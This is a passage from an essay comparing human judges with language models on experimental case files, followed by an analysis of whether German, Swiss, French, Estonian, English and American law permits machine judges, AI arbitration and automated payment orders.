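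*The ICTY Experiment* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2018), an earlier summary of the project, reported results for 331 judges and stated that their written reasons, unlike their reading patterns, "conform to the clichés about their jurisdictions". The published finding is narrower and should prevail. It is that the reasons vary by country, but not along the divide between civil law and common law. The two statements may be closer than they look, because clichés can be about a country rather than a legal tradition. For example, French judgments are reputed to be short and German ones long, although both countries have civil law.

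Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) looked at the Chinese judges separately. Chinese law forbids judges to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and most judges had said in surveys that precedent played at most a marginal role in their decisions. In the experiment, they usually opened the precedents before the statutes and spent longer on them. Precedent also seemed to influence their decisions significantly, although they rarely mentioned it. Across all seven countries, however, precedent had almost no effect, and a result from one country's judges is more likely to be due to chance. The reading habits are stronger evidence because the computer measured them directly.

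Research on real judgments also finds less contrast between civil law and common law courts than the textbooks suggest. *New Empirical Study in Comparative Law*, on the blog Conflict of Laws, summarises a comparison of the highest courts of England, France and Germany, based on 40 opinions per court from the 1880s and 40 from 2007 to 2016. The English and German courts differed only in degree. Most German opinions from the 1880s already cited and distinguished precedents.

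Spamann does think that the traditions differ in how they recruit judges, as he explained in a lecture that Harvard Law School reported as *The Myths and Reality of Common and Civil Law*. An English judge who used to be a barrister probably owns a home and may have employed people, whereas a young French judge may only have been a tenant and an employee. He suspects that this affects how they see disputes over rent and dismissal. If so, tradition would influence results through the judge's background, which is a realist explanation. Software trained on past judgments could then absorb that influence along with the law.

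The seven-country experiment has important limits as a test of legal tradition. War crimes law was foreign to nearly all the participants, so the German and French judges were not working with their own codes. There were also only about 17 judges for each of the 18 combinations of precedent, defendant and anchor, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the traditions.

*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) uses machine learning on 18,937 French appeal court rulings about where children should live after their parents separate, to test whether individual judges' decision patterns influence the outcome. Zambrano strictly pseudonymised the data to comply with French privacy law. The study challenges the assumption, used in many prediction programs, that judges are neutral and apply the law uniformly. As in other studies of real cases, however, two judges' rulings may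 also differ because the judges hear cases from different families.

### A car accident under a rule and a standard

Klerman and Spamann (2024) tested 61 US federal judges on a more ordinary dispute. They registered their plan in advance and gave the judges 50 minutes. In the case, Beatrice Parker was severely injured in a car driven by her friend Gary Rodgers, and a court valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law allowed the whole sum, while Kansas law, as given in the file, capped such damages at $250,000. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied.

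Three details varied, each in two ways, which produced 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions:

- The court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule: apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard: the court looks for the state that has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute and uses its law. The precedents supplied pointed to the state where both parties lived.
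- The accident happened in Kansas while both friends lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic person, for instance a paramedic instead of a drug dealer.

In one version, the court is in South Dakota, the accident happened in Kansas and Rodgers is sympathetic. Both friends lived in Nebraska, so the standard leads to Nebraska law and an award of $750,000, about half of which Rodgers would have to pay himself. A judge who felt sorry for him would prefer Kansas law, which cuts the award by two thirds, and a judge who simply applied the law of the accident's location would also choose it. Nine of the twelve judges with this version chose Nebraska law, which the researchers counted as correct.

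That result no longer looks like obedience to the law when the facts are reversed. In one version, the accident happened in Nebraska, both friends lived in Kansas, and Parker was the sympathetic one. The South Dakota standard then led to Kansas law, but only 2 of 11 judges applied Kansas law. The table below combines the sympathetic and unsympathetic versions.

| Court | Accident in | Both lived in | Correct law | Judges who applied it |
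|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 7 of 8 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 3 of 5 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 |

Of the 61 judges, 32 (52%) were correct, about what guessing would produce. They did better under the rule (10 of 13) than under the standard (22 of 48), but Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that rules constrain judges more, or that the law mattered at all. Sympathy had no detectable effect, so the most striking result of the war crimes experiment did not recur in an everyday case.

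The judges' choices were not entirely random. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2023) reports some bias towards plaintiffs and a tendency to apply the law of the accident's location even where the standard was supposed to govern. Of the 61 judges, 42 chose Nebraska law, which gave the plaintiff the full award, though it was the correct choice for only 33. Many may have disliked a cap that denied a badly injured woman, whoever she was, two thirds of her damages.

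### Language models on the same files

Eric Posner, a law professor in Chicago, and Shivam Saran, an independent researcher, gave both cases to language models. In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026), they used GPT-4o, OpenAI's most advanced model when they began, as the judge and ran each version of the war crimes appeal 25 times. The trial judgment was too long for the model to process with the rest of the file, so GPT-4o first summarised the judgment and the precedent. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The rates are approximate and were calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

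| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o followed the precedent, though less closely than the students did, and the defendant's character had no significant effect on its decisions. The table also shows a weakness in the original finding about judges. Nearly all their apparent sympathy comes from the versions in which the precedent supported conviction. They also upheld Horvat's conviction twice as often when the precedent was against it, which neither formalism nor realism predicts. The rates imply a gap of about 37 percentage points between the two defendants. Spamann and Klöhn originally reported a gap of 45 percent, in an abstract that gave the number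 of judges as 32 rather than the 31 in later papers.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model decide more like professional judges. When they told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, it mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but dismissed it. When they asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it forecast 17 or 18 votes for conviction in every version. It could predict that judges with different philosophies would disagree, but when told to decide as a realist, it upheld the conviction each time and added policy arguments in favour of the precedent.

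The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's decisions under only one change of instructions, which had it assess the trial judgment as a legal scholar. Posner and Saran describe this as a step towards human judging, but they also report that GPT-4o was more likely to endorse the conviction of the sympathetic man, the reverse of what the judges had done.

The car accident case produced the most lopsided result. In *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-5 read the complete file and decided each of the eight versions 25 times. All 200 answers were legally correct, and Posner and Saran found its short opinions clear and accurate. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 92% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 were each right 50% of the time.

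GPT-5's training data might have included the answers, so Posner and Saran tested for this. When they asked it to name the academic project behind the file, it failed and more than once attributed the project to the American law professor Cass Sunstein. It also applied the Kansas cap in the file, although the state's supreme court had struck down the real one in 2019.

### What counts as an error

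Comparing 100% with 52% assumes that every version has one correct answer. That is true under Wyoming's rule but may not be under South Dakota's looser standard. The South Dakota standard draws on the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential private summary of American law, under which courts consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. If both parties live in one state, that state is only "likely" to have the most significant relationship.

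Klerman and Spamann reply that South Dakota's courts have in practice turned this into a rule favouring the common home state. Posner and Saran are not convinced, and quote a judge who chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and all the medical treatment were there, and who found the shared home in Nebraska trivial by comparison. They think this judge may have weighed the factors differently without making a mistake.

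This example is a poor one because the judge also wrote that Rodgers's time in Nebraska might have been accidental, because of his imprisonment. Posner and Saran's appendix lists that remark as a factual error, since the file says both friends had always lived in Nebraska. Many other wrong answers also came from misreading the case, which is not an exercise of discretion. Rodgers moved to the court's state after the accident, and 14 of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota treated the friends as living in different states, although the law considers where they lived at the time of the accident. GPT-4o made this mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers for one of the South Dakota situations.

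Counting only the Wyoming cases avoids the argument. The judges were right in 10 of 13 of those cases and GPT-5 in 100 of 100. GPT-5 still does better, but the gap falls from 48 percentage points to 23, and the human figure now depends on 13 people. Both judges who wrongly avoided the cap in Wyoming openly invoked a public policy exception.

The setting also put the judges at a disadvantage. They had 50 minutes and no law clerks or colleagues, and nobody's money depended on the result. A clerk would probably have noticed the confusion about Rodgers's move. GPT-5 received an earlier judge's findings of fact, the parties' arguments, and every authority they cited. Much of a trial judge's work is deciding whom to believe, and neither experiment tested that. The 52% and the 100% are therefore poor estimates of how often American judges get the law right and how a model would perform in a real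 court.

### Would the model decide the same way again?

Posner and Saran got their 200 correct answers by running one model, GPT-5, repeatedly on eight similar files, with some randomness in how it chose its words. The answers therefore measure how stable that model is on those files and should not be counted as the decisions of 200 judges. GPT-5 was perfectly stable, even when Posner and Saran changed the instructions to say that it was taking part in an experiment and that they had deliberately varied the details.

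Language models have been less consistent in other tests. In an experiment reviewed by Posner and Saran, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in a series of hypothetical disputes. Even with randomness set to zero, some models gave different answers to an identical question in up to half the cases. Jonathan Choi found that small changes in a question's wording could change a model's answer, and that different models often gave different answers. These results come largely from older models, and the accident case suggests that newer ones are more consistent, at least where the law is fairly clear. A close case would be a harder test, because a slight change in the weight a model gives each argument could reverse the outcome.

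GPT-4.1's results show that a model can be consistent and still be wrong. In the accident case, it applied the law of the parties' home state every time, under both the standard and the rule, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. In the war crimes appeal, the same model was erratic. It tended to decide against the precedent at one randomness setting but followed the precedent at a slightly higher setting.

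Inconsistency among human judges limits the damage from a single misunderstanding. If one judge in Wyoming misreads the rule, the next may read it correctly, and an appeal can correct the first. If every court in the state used GPT-4.1, they would all make the same mistake, and an appeal court using the model would uphold it.

### The realist reply

If models do follow the letter of the law more closely than judges, a realist can answer that this makes them worse at the job. In this view, judges see the people harmed by rules that legislatures wrote in advance, and by occasionally bending those rules they prevent absurd results and help the public accept the courts. Posner and Saran take this argument seriously in *Judge AI*. They add that GPT-4o decided much as law students do, and that hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than experienced professionals.

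The comparison with students proves less than it seems to, because two groups can agree on one case and still differ greatly in other respects. Their reasoning differed even here. Policy came up in 63% of the students' explanations, 16% of the judges' and none of GPT-4o's. Students' lack of experience also doesn't make all their habits bad. If they are better at ignoring whether a defendant is likeable, judges may lose that skill as they gain experience.

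Whether a departure from the law is defensible depends on its motive. The judges in the war crimes appeal had to decide whether a crime has a certain element. An answer that varies with the defendant's later good works is hard to defend, and no judge defended it in writing. Whether courts may leave such motives out of their stated reasons is a separate question. Dislike of the damages cap is a more respectable motive, since it would apply to any seriously injured plaintiff. Courts in fourteen American states have struck down such caps. The Kansas Supreme Court did so in 2019, a year or two after Klerman and Spamann's judges took part, holding that the cap violated the right to a jury trial. Some of the judges who "erred" thus anticipated a change in the law. But the Kansas court made that change publicly and gave reasons that others could criticise, whereas a trial judge who quietly applies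 the more generous state's law does not.

The same dispute arises on a larger scale over bail in New York, where state law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will flee. Posner and Saran cite Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who calculated that a statistical model could cut the number of people jailed before trial by 41.9% without any increase in crime. The model did better partly because many judges also considered public safety and how serious the charge was. A formalist would say that these judges undermined the statute and that thousands of people were in jail as a result. A realist could reply that they were protecting the public from a statute that ignores danger, but this is difficult to defend because, by Kleinberg and colleagues' calculation, the extra detention did not make the public safer.

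It is uncertain why the models are so formalist. Posner and Saran suggest that models learn from judgments and textbooks, which present the official version of judging, or that developers have trained them to respect the law. If the first explanation is right, models would learn the reasoning that judges put in writing more readily than the way they actually decide cases. The same would be true in Germany and France, where judgments present the result as a deduction from the code.

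### The missing test with a European code

Posner and Saran tested GPT-4o under the statute of an international tribunal and GPT-5 under American state law, so their two papers offer no direct evidence on how a model would decide under a German, Swiss, French or Estonian code. Their review does include European studies. In one, researchers trained a small model to answer questions on French law through explicit chains of deduction. In another, the best models scored above 80% on nearly 5,000 questions about Portuguese law. Like the Swiss exam questions in LEXam, these tests measure legal knowledge and reasoning, but they do not vary a party's character to see whether an irrelevant detail changes the decision.

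The accident case would be easy to adapt for a German court. With two countries in place of Kansas and Nebraska, the court would apply the EU's Rome II Regulation of 2007. Its general rule is to apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, as in Wyoming. If both parties live in the same country, that country's law applies instead, as in South Dakota's precedents. A further exception leaves the court some discretion when the case is manifestly more closely connected to another country. The regulation therefore combines the experiment's rule and its standard in a single article.

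It also specifies that the parties' homes are determined "at the time when the damage occurs". Those words settle the question that misled 14 of the American judges and produced most of GPT-4o's errors. German judges and older language models might well do better with this text, but the cause would be careful drafting, and an American legislature could enact the same sentence.

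## Must a judge be human?

GPT-5 made no legal mistakes in 200 runs of the car accident case, but accuracy alone would not entitle a program to decide real disputes. Constitutions and human rights treaties determine who may judge, and most were written when nobody expected nonhuman judges.

German lawyers have developed an unusually detailed argument that a judge must be a person. In May 2022 the presidents of Germany's higher regional courts, together with the president of the Federal Court of Justice, resolved that the Basic Law, the German constitution, forbids a "decision robot" (*Entscheidungsroboter*). Their background paper, *Einsatz von KI und algorithmischen Systemen in der Justiz* (2022), gives the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

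1. Article 92 entrusts judicial power to "the judges".
2. A judge in this sense is a natural person, meaning a human being.
3. A program that takes the final decision in a case exercises judicial power.
4. The Basic Law therefore forbids such a program.

Other articles support the conclusion. Under Article 97, judges are independent and subject only to the law. Article 101 guarantees everyone their "lawful judge", the one to whom general rules assign the case in advance. Article 103 gives everyone the right to be heard in court. The presidents' resolution carries weight but is not a judgment, and the Federal Constitutional Court has not yet had to decide whether a machine may judge.

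### Testing the German argument

Article 92 covers only part of a court's work. The presidents' paper defines a judicial decision as finding and pronouncing what is lawful in a case, and software that extracts names and dates from a file does not do this. The article also does not apply to *Rechtspfleger*, the court officers who handle land registers, enforcement and legal costs. According to the paper, a machine cannot replace them either, but their independence comes from an ordinary statute, which the German parliament could amend by a simple majority. Much court automation, including payment orders, falls in this area.

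The claim that "judge" means a human being needs more support. The paper cites the German Judges Act, which requires candidates to have "social competence" and to swear that they will judge according to their conscience. In his statement to the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, Nink adds that it would be strange for a minister to appoint ChatGPT and hand it a certificate. But an ordinary statute can't settle what the constitution means; otherwise, parliament could admit machines by rewriting the Judges Act. Wolff (2022), in *Algorithmen als Richter*, a doctoral thesis on machine judges, therefore treats the independent meaning of constitutional terms as a separate question.

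The Basic Law itself provides better evidence. Article 97 also protects permanent judges against dismissal, transfer and early retirement, which makes little sense for software. This confirms that the drafters had people in mind in 1949, although it can't show that they considered machines and rejected them. Faber (2025) calls the argument from Article 97 circular, because it assumes what it is supposed to prove, that a judge must be human. The criticism is fair for Article 97 but weaker for Article 92, because when a constitution gives a power to the holders of a particular office, anyone who wants to give it to something else has to explain why no amendment is necessary.

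An amendment would need a two-thirds majority in both legislative chambers. Even that might not be enough, because Article 79 protects human dignity and the basic principles of the state from any amendment. Wolff therefore also examines whether this protection covers the human judge.

The argument from Article 101 depends entirely on Article 92. As Nink notes, Article 101 has no separate concept of a judge, so it can't help prove that judges must be human. But if Article 92 excludes machines, Article 101 adds a remedy, because a party whose case went to a machine could complain of losing the lawful judge.

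On Article 103, Nink argues that a party may expect whoever listens in the courtroom to decide the case. A program that conducted the whole hearing would meet that expectation, and German courts can already decide on written submissions alone if the parties agree. Nink also argues that language programs miss nuances of speech and context. Whether programs understand enough is a factual question, and Nink's answer dates from June 2023.

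The presidents' paper has the same weakness where it discusses ability. It argues that a judge bound by law must be able to weigh values, recognise exceptions and consider the social consequences of a decision with empathy, and that a machine cannot do this. Elsewhere the paper, published six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, lists subsumption and vague legal terms among the things that AI seemed unable to model. Arguments about what machines can't do become weaker as the machines improve, so the German ban is safest where it rests on the allocation of power in Article 92.

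The presidents revised their position in May 2026. Their resolution, *Grundlagenpapier 2026 zum Einsatz von KI und algorithmischen Systemen in der Justiz* (2026), recommends AI for preparing and structuring work but maintains that AI does not replace judicial decisions. It also rejects using AI to cut staff.

According to Nink, the literature unanimously holds that fully replacing judges is prohibited, and he cites Wolff among the supporters of this view. That unanimity may be weakening. In *Der Robo-Judge und das Grundgesetz*, Stummvoll (2025) identifies the need for value judgments and the danger of discrimination as the two main obstacles, and proposes solutions to both that would leave a strict constitutional ban open to challenge.

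Some German practitioners also state the requirement more loosely. At a panel reported in the Hessian justice ministry's *Newsletter Forum KI* (2025), the state's justice minister and the other speakers agreed that people must have access to a human judge before a court decision becomes final and binding. Read literally, this would let a machine decide first, as long as a dissatisfied party could still go to a judge. The presidents' reading of Article 92 rules that out if the machine's decision counts as a judgment.

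### Switzerland, France and Estonia

The main guarantees in the Swiss Federal Constitution of 1999 refer to courts, whereas those in the Basic Law refer to judges. Article 29a entitles everyone in a legal dispute to a decision by a judicial authority, though statutes may make exceptions for special categories of case. Article 30 requires a lawfully constituted, competent, independent and impartial court. Neither article mentions a natural person. Article 143, however, opens the Federal Supreme Court to everyone who is entitled to vote in federal elections. This limits membership to adult Swiss citizens, which excludes software without relying on a theory of what judging is. For the cantonal courts, which hear nearly all cases first, a requirement that judges be human has to come from Articles 29a and 30 or from cantonal law.

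The Federal Office of Justice concluded in a legal analysis that existing Swiss law applies fully to AI. Articles 29a and 30 would therefore apply to a machine court, but that doesn't settle whether a machine can be a court. Weber lists procedural guarantees, the separation of powers and democratic legitimacy among the considerations for court software. Nadja Braun Binder, a professor of public law in Basel, has written mainly about automated decisions by agencies, where Article 29a is the safeguard. Arguments for automating agency decisions don't necessarily apply to judges, because the highest court's mistakes can't be appealed within the country.

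In France, the constitution of 1958 makes judges irremovable and names the judicial authority as the guardian of individual liberty. Irremovability protects a person's career, so the drafters plainly assumed that judges would be human, but they didn't state this as a requirement. France's most explicit limit on machine judgment is in an ordinary statute, the data protection act of 1978. The Cour de cassation reached a similar practical result without any constitutional argument when it found no need for AI in judicial decision-making.

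Estonia's constitution of 1992 provides that only courts administer justice, that judges hold office for life, and that only a court judgment can remove them. The text again implies that judges are human. After the newspaper stories about a robot judge, the justice ministry issued a denial, which *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) cites. The denial covers both small claims and general court proceedings, but it is a statement of policy, so a later government could change it.

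### A tribunal established by law

Germany, Switzerland, France, Estonia and the United Kingdom are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 guarantees a fair and public hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The European Court of Human Rights defines a tribunal by its function. In *Belilos v Switzerland* (1988), it described a tribunal as a body that decides matters within its competence by applying rules of law after a prescribed procedure, which a program could arguably do.

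The Lausanne police board in *Belilos*, which had fined a woman for joining an unauthorised demonstration, failed for another reason. Its only member was a municipal official, and ordinary citizens would tend to see him as a member of the police, loyal to his colleagues. A program that a justice ministry commissions and updates would face a similar objection, even if its answers were impartial.

*Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020) is less favourable to machines. Iceland's justice minister had replaced four of the 15 candidates whom an expert committee ranked highest for a new appeal court. The Strasbourg court found a violation and held that a tribunal, by its nature, consists of judges selected on merit, with technical competence and moral integrity. Tests can measure a program's competence, but it is hard to say what moral integrity would mean for a program. But the case was about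 political appointments, and the court had no reason to consider software.

Sir Geoffrey Vos heads the non-criminal courts of England and Wales as Master of the Rolls. In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2025) concluded that an AI is probably not an independent and impartial tribunal, though he could see both sides. He argued that a machine can only mimic independence because its training and programming dictate its response, but he conceded that upbringing and education shape human judges too. In the end he relied more on machines' inability to feel mercy or sympathy. That is a reason to value human judges, but it has no obvious connection with independence or impartiality.

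A machine might be allowed to make the first decision in a case even if it does not count as a tribunal. In *Öztürk v Germany* (1984), the Strasbourg court accepted that administrative authorities may punish minor offences if the person can then take the matter to a proper tribunal. Ordinary courts, however, must meet Article 6 at first instance under *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), even if their decisions can be appealed. A government would therefore face less legal risk if it used a machine at an administrative stage before a case reaches the courts than if it used one within the courts.

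### American judges without law degrees

Article III of the US Constitution lets federal judges keep their offices "during good Behaviour" and protects their pay. Article VI requires federal and state judicial officers to swear or affirm that they will support the Constitution. As in Europe, these provisions are worded as if judges are people. State courts, which hear most American cases, are outside Article III but bound by the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law.

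The Supreme Court has had to decide how much legal training officials need to satisfy due process and related guarantees. In *Shadwick v City of Tampa* (1972), a man challenged his arrest for impaired driving because a court clerk, who was not a lawyer, had issued the warrant. The Court unanimously upheld the practice. It held that whoever issues a warrant must be neutral and detached and able to determine whether there is probable cause for the arrest, and that the clerks met both conditions.

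In *North v Russell* (1976), a coal miner without legal training, sitting as a judge in the small town of Lynch, Kentucky, had tried a man for drunk driving and sentenced him to 30 days in jail. The US Supreme Court found no breach of due process, because the defendant could demand a new trial before a judge who was a lawyer.

The conditions in *Shadwick* could still apply if a program replaced the clerk. The program could be independent of the police, and tests could show how well it recognises probable cause. But *Shadwick* and *North* both compared one group of people with another, and in *North* the defendant could still get a final decision from a trained human judge. The cases are therefore better authority for letting a machine issue warrants or provisionally decide traffic cases than for letting one send people to prison.

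No American court appears to have applied either decision to a machine, and some of the best-known scholarly work relies on other arguments. Eugene Volokh, in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), proposed evaluating a program by its written opinions and argued that their origin should not matter if they persuade expert readers as well as human judges' opinions do. Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), doubted that people have a general right to a human decision and thought a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve them better.

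### Vos's proposal and the power of Parliament

England has no entrenched constitution, so Parliament can decide by ordinary statute who or what judges cases. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, for example, provides for automatic convictions when people plead guilty online to certain minor offences. English courts can declare a statute incompatible with Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but they can't strike it down. This difference from Germany comes from the lack of an entrenched constitution rather than from the common law, since the United States is a common law country with an entrenched constitution.

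Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, nevertheless calls the right to a human decision "deeply entrenched in our constitutional settlement". He argues that courts cannot abandon it without legislation, but he expects that change to come. His standard example is a personal injury claim, in which the parties might prefer an AI to fix the damages in minutes on established principles instead of waiting two years for a judge to reach much the same figure. A right of appeal to a human judge would make the offer more attractive. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Routine judicial decision-making "will be informed or directed by machines"*, he told a Scottish audience that programs would decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges". Janes (2026), in *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*, reports that another English judge, Joanna Smith, has suggested using AI for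 traffic and parking disputes.

Vos has also changed his mind about cases that call for empathy. He once said that people would never accept machine decisions in them. By 2025 he acknowledged that some people might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a child custody dispute.

The value of his proposal depends on the kind of appeal. As Vos notes, English appeal courts do not reverse a decision merely because they would have seen the facts differently. Such an appeal would leave most of a machine's findings in place, and no person would have decided the case. The defendant in *North* had a much stronger safeguard, because his second trial started afresh. Giving a complete rehearing to everyone who asks would preserve the human judge, but the savings would shrink as more people asked.

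Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, calls the replacement of judges a "democratic question" in *AI and Civil Justice* (2026). He thinks the public, who pay for the courts, should answer it rather than judges. He guesses that taxpayers would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle but would want a person where they might lose their liberty, home, children or solvency. English law could draw such a line by statute, but on the presidents' reading German law could not, because Article 92 applies to a €400 claim as much as to a murder trial.

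### What people lose without a human judge

One thing lost without a human judge is responsibility for the decision. The German presidents argue that a person who cannot follow how a learning system reached its result cannot answer for the decision. But judges' legal liability is already limited. English and American judges are largely immune from claims over their rulings, and German law compensates people for a wrong judgment only where the judge's breach of duty was a crime. Judges are still publicly responsible, because a named person signs the judgment, and colleagues, journalists and appeal courts can criticise that person's work. A ministry could answer for a program's general performance, but nobody would have considered the individual litigant's case before it was decided.

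Empathy matters more in some cases than in others. Nink points out that judges also calm conflicts, particularly emotional ones. Vos argues that in decisions about children or the end of life, people may care less about the right answer than about whether society can accept the outcome. A claim over a delayed flight raises few such concerns. Empathy can also favour the wrong person. The defendant's character seemed to sway the judges in the war crimes appeal, but not the model that Posner and Saran tested.

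Human bias is therefore a good reason to test machines, but it isn't enough to justify replacing judges. The German presidents warn that programs for sentencing or predicting reoffending may discriminate too. Their background paper adds that a high risk score can be self-fulfilling if it keeps people in prison longer and the extra time makes them more likely to reoffend.

The objection from democratic legitimacy is partly about ownership. Briggs observes that English judges swear an oath and answer to professional rules, while a few large companies, mostly American, own the AI platforms and owe the United Kingdom no loyalty. Public ownership could solve that problem. Parliament could also approve a particular program by name, which would give the program a more direct democratic mandate than most career judges have. But members of parliament, who can read a statute before they vote on it,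 could judge a language model only by its test results and would have to trust that it would behave similarly in new cases.

Arguments from dignity are harder to test. Nink argues from Article 1 of the Basic Law that the state must not sacrifice the individual's rights and dignity for efficiency, and he quotes the constitution of Bremen, which ranks human beings above technology and machines. In 2019 the American scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson made the idea more definite, arguing that in a democracy those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment, so that the roles could be reversed. A judge who jails someone for drunk driving could later be arrested for the same offence, but a program could not. This argument is strong for punishment but much weaker for a dispute between an airline and a passenger, who will probably never be in each other's position.

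Delay can also violate people's rights. Article 6 guarantees a hearing "within a reasonable time" in the same sentence as an independent tribunal, so a hearing before a human judge that comes years too late does not satisfy it. Briggs expects the problem to grow, because people without lawyers can now use AI to produce a passable claim in seconds, while judges still need far longer to read one. A decade ago, the English non-criminal courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year, but the pandemic eliminated it, and he doubts that taxpayers will fund many more judges. This is a strong case for automating some of the courts' work. Courts would have to automate the decision itself only if they could not save enough time elsewhere, and Briggs thinks that help with research and summaries will save far too little.

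In *What a difference a year makes*, a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Vos asked whether a convicted offender should be able to choose to be sentenced by a machine. The offender's consent would partly answer the objection from dignity, since nobody would have imposed the machine on them. However, the public and the victim also have an interest in the sentence, and they would not have consented to the use of a machine.

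### AI arbitration and the limits of consent

Arbitration gives consent a much larger role. The parties agree to submit their dispute to a private decision-maker, whose award binds them and can be enforced by the courts. Vos sees no great objection if they choose a machine, just as they may choose the applicable law. He reports that in December 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The program evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator then reviews. He expects that some parties will eventually do without the human to save money.

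He also mentions the 60 million or so disputes a year that eBay settles within 24 hours, probably without human involvement. These settlements are weak evidence of what people would accept from an arbitrator, because a marketplace's refund decision lacks the legal force of an arbitral award and most users have too little at stake to pursue the matter.

Parties who agree to arbitrate in England give up a state judge and usually a public hearing. They can also exclude appeals on points of law. But they cannot opt out of the mandatory rules in the Arbitration Act 1996. The arbitrator must act fairly and impartially, and a court can set aside an award for serious irregularity. Vos suggests that a losing party might invoke this power by arguing that a machine-made award is contrary to public policy. Another mandatory rule makes an arbitrator's authority personal and ends it on the arbitrator's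 death, so a court might doubt that software can be an arbitrator under the Act. In that case, the parties' agreement could still bind them as an ordinary contract, but they would lose the special enforcement rules for awards.

French law is clearer, because its code of civil procedure allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator in domestic arbitration. The American model, with a human who really takes the decision, could satisfy that rule, but a purely automated award could not, whatever the parties had agreed. Under the New York Convention of 1958, a court may also refuse to enforce a foreign award that conflicts with its own country's public policy, so an AI award that is valid in London might be unenforceable in another country where the loser keeps its assets.

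Consent must also be genuine. In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), the Strasbourg court held that a speed skater who had to accept arbitration to compete professionally had not chosen it freely, and was therefore entitled to the guarantees of Article 6, including the public hearing she had asked for. English law treats an arbitration clause in a consumer contract as unfair for claims of up to £5,000, while American courts generally enforce such clauses even when the consumer had no chance to negotiate. AI arbitration would save the most money, relative to the sum in dispute, in small consumer cases, where people rarely read the clause. Vos himself told an audience in Sydney that courts should resist autonomous machine judgments unless the parties have given fully informed consent (Sinha, 2026, *UK judge says AI will decide cases*).

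Even informed consent covers only the parties' own rights. Two companies can settle a construction debt as they like, but parents cannot bind their child by agreeing to let a machine decide where the child will live. The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction for public courts in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v Schor* (1986), holding that a litigant may waive the personal right to a judge with the protections of Article III but cannot consent to a breach of the separation of powers. Article 92 of the Basic Law also allocates public power, so on the presidents' reading, two German companies that both wanted a machine judge could seek one in arbitration but not in a state court.

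## Payment orders and other decisions that no judge examines

Courts in countries that require human judges still issue huge numbers of binding orders that no judge has read. Most require someone to pay a fairly small debt. The usual justification is that the debtor had a chance to object and didn't, so the court had no dispute to decide.

### The Estonian "robot judge"

In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for contract disputes of up to €7,000. Both sides would upload their documents, the program would decide, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. Newspapers and many law journals repeated the story. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project "or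 even an ambition".

The same statement described Estonia's existing system, in which a single court department handled all domestic applications for payment orders, about half of the country's non-criminal cases. Court officials ran the procedure with software that monitored deadlines and generated and sent all the documents, while people checked details such as debtors' addresses. According to the European e-Justice Portal, the department is in the town of Haapsalu and accepts only electronic applications.

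The Estonian software handles claims that nobody has disputed. If the debtor objects, the case either ends or goes to a human judge. *Wired* named the right country and roughly the right size of claim, but it wrongly described a program that weighs two sides of a dispute.

Since 31 May 2014, Estonia's code of civil procedure has allowed the information system to issue payment orders by itself, without a signature, if it can verify the legal conditions automatically. But eight years later, the ministry still described automating the procedure as a plan.

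### From application to order

Riigi Teataja, the official gazette, publishes the code in English. Before a reform in 2026, a phone company that claimed €420 in unpaid bills and €60 in late interest from a customer would have gone through these steps:

1. **Application.** The company states the sum and briefly describes the facts and the evidence it could produce in an ordinary case. It confirms that the debt is due and that it has told the truth, knowing that a deliberate lie may be a crime.
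2. **Check.** The court has ten working days. The claim must normally come from a contract and may not exceed €8,000 in total. The extras (here €60) may not exceed the main debt. If the customer is a consumer, the cost of any credit and the late-payment rate must stay under fixed ceilings.
3. **Proposal.** The court sends the customer a proposal to pay and a form for objecting. The proposal has to explain that the court has not looked closely at whether the company is entitled to the money.
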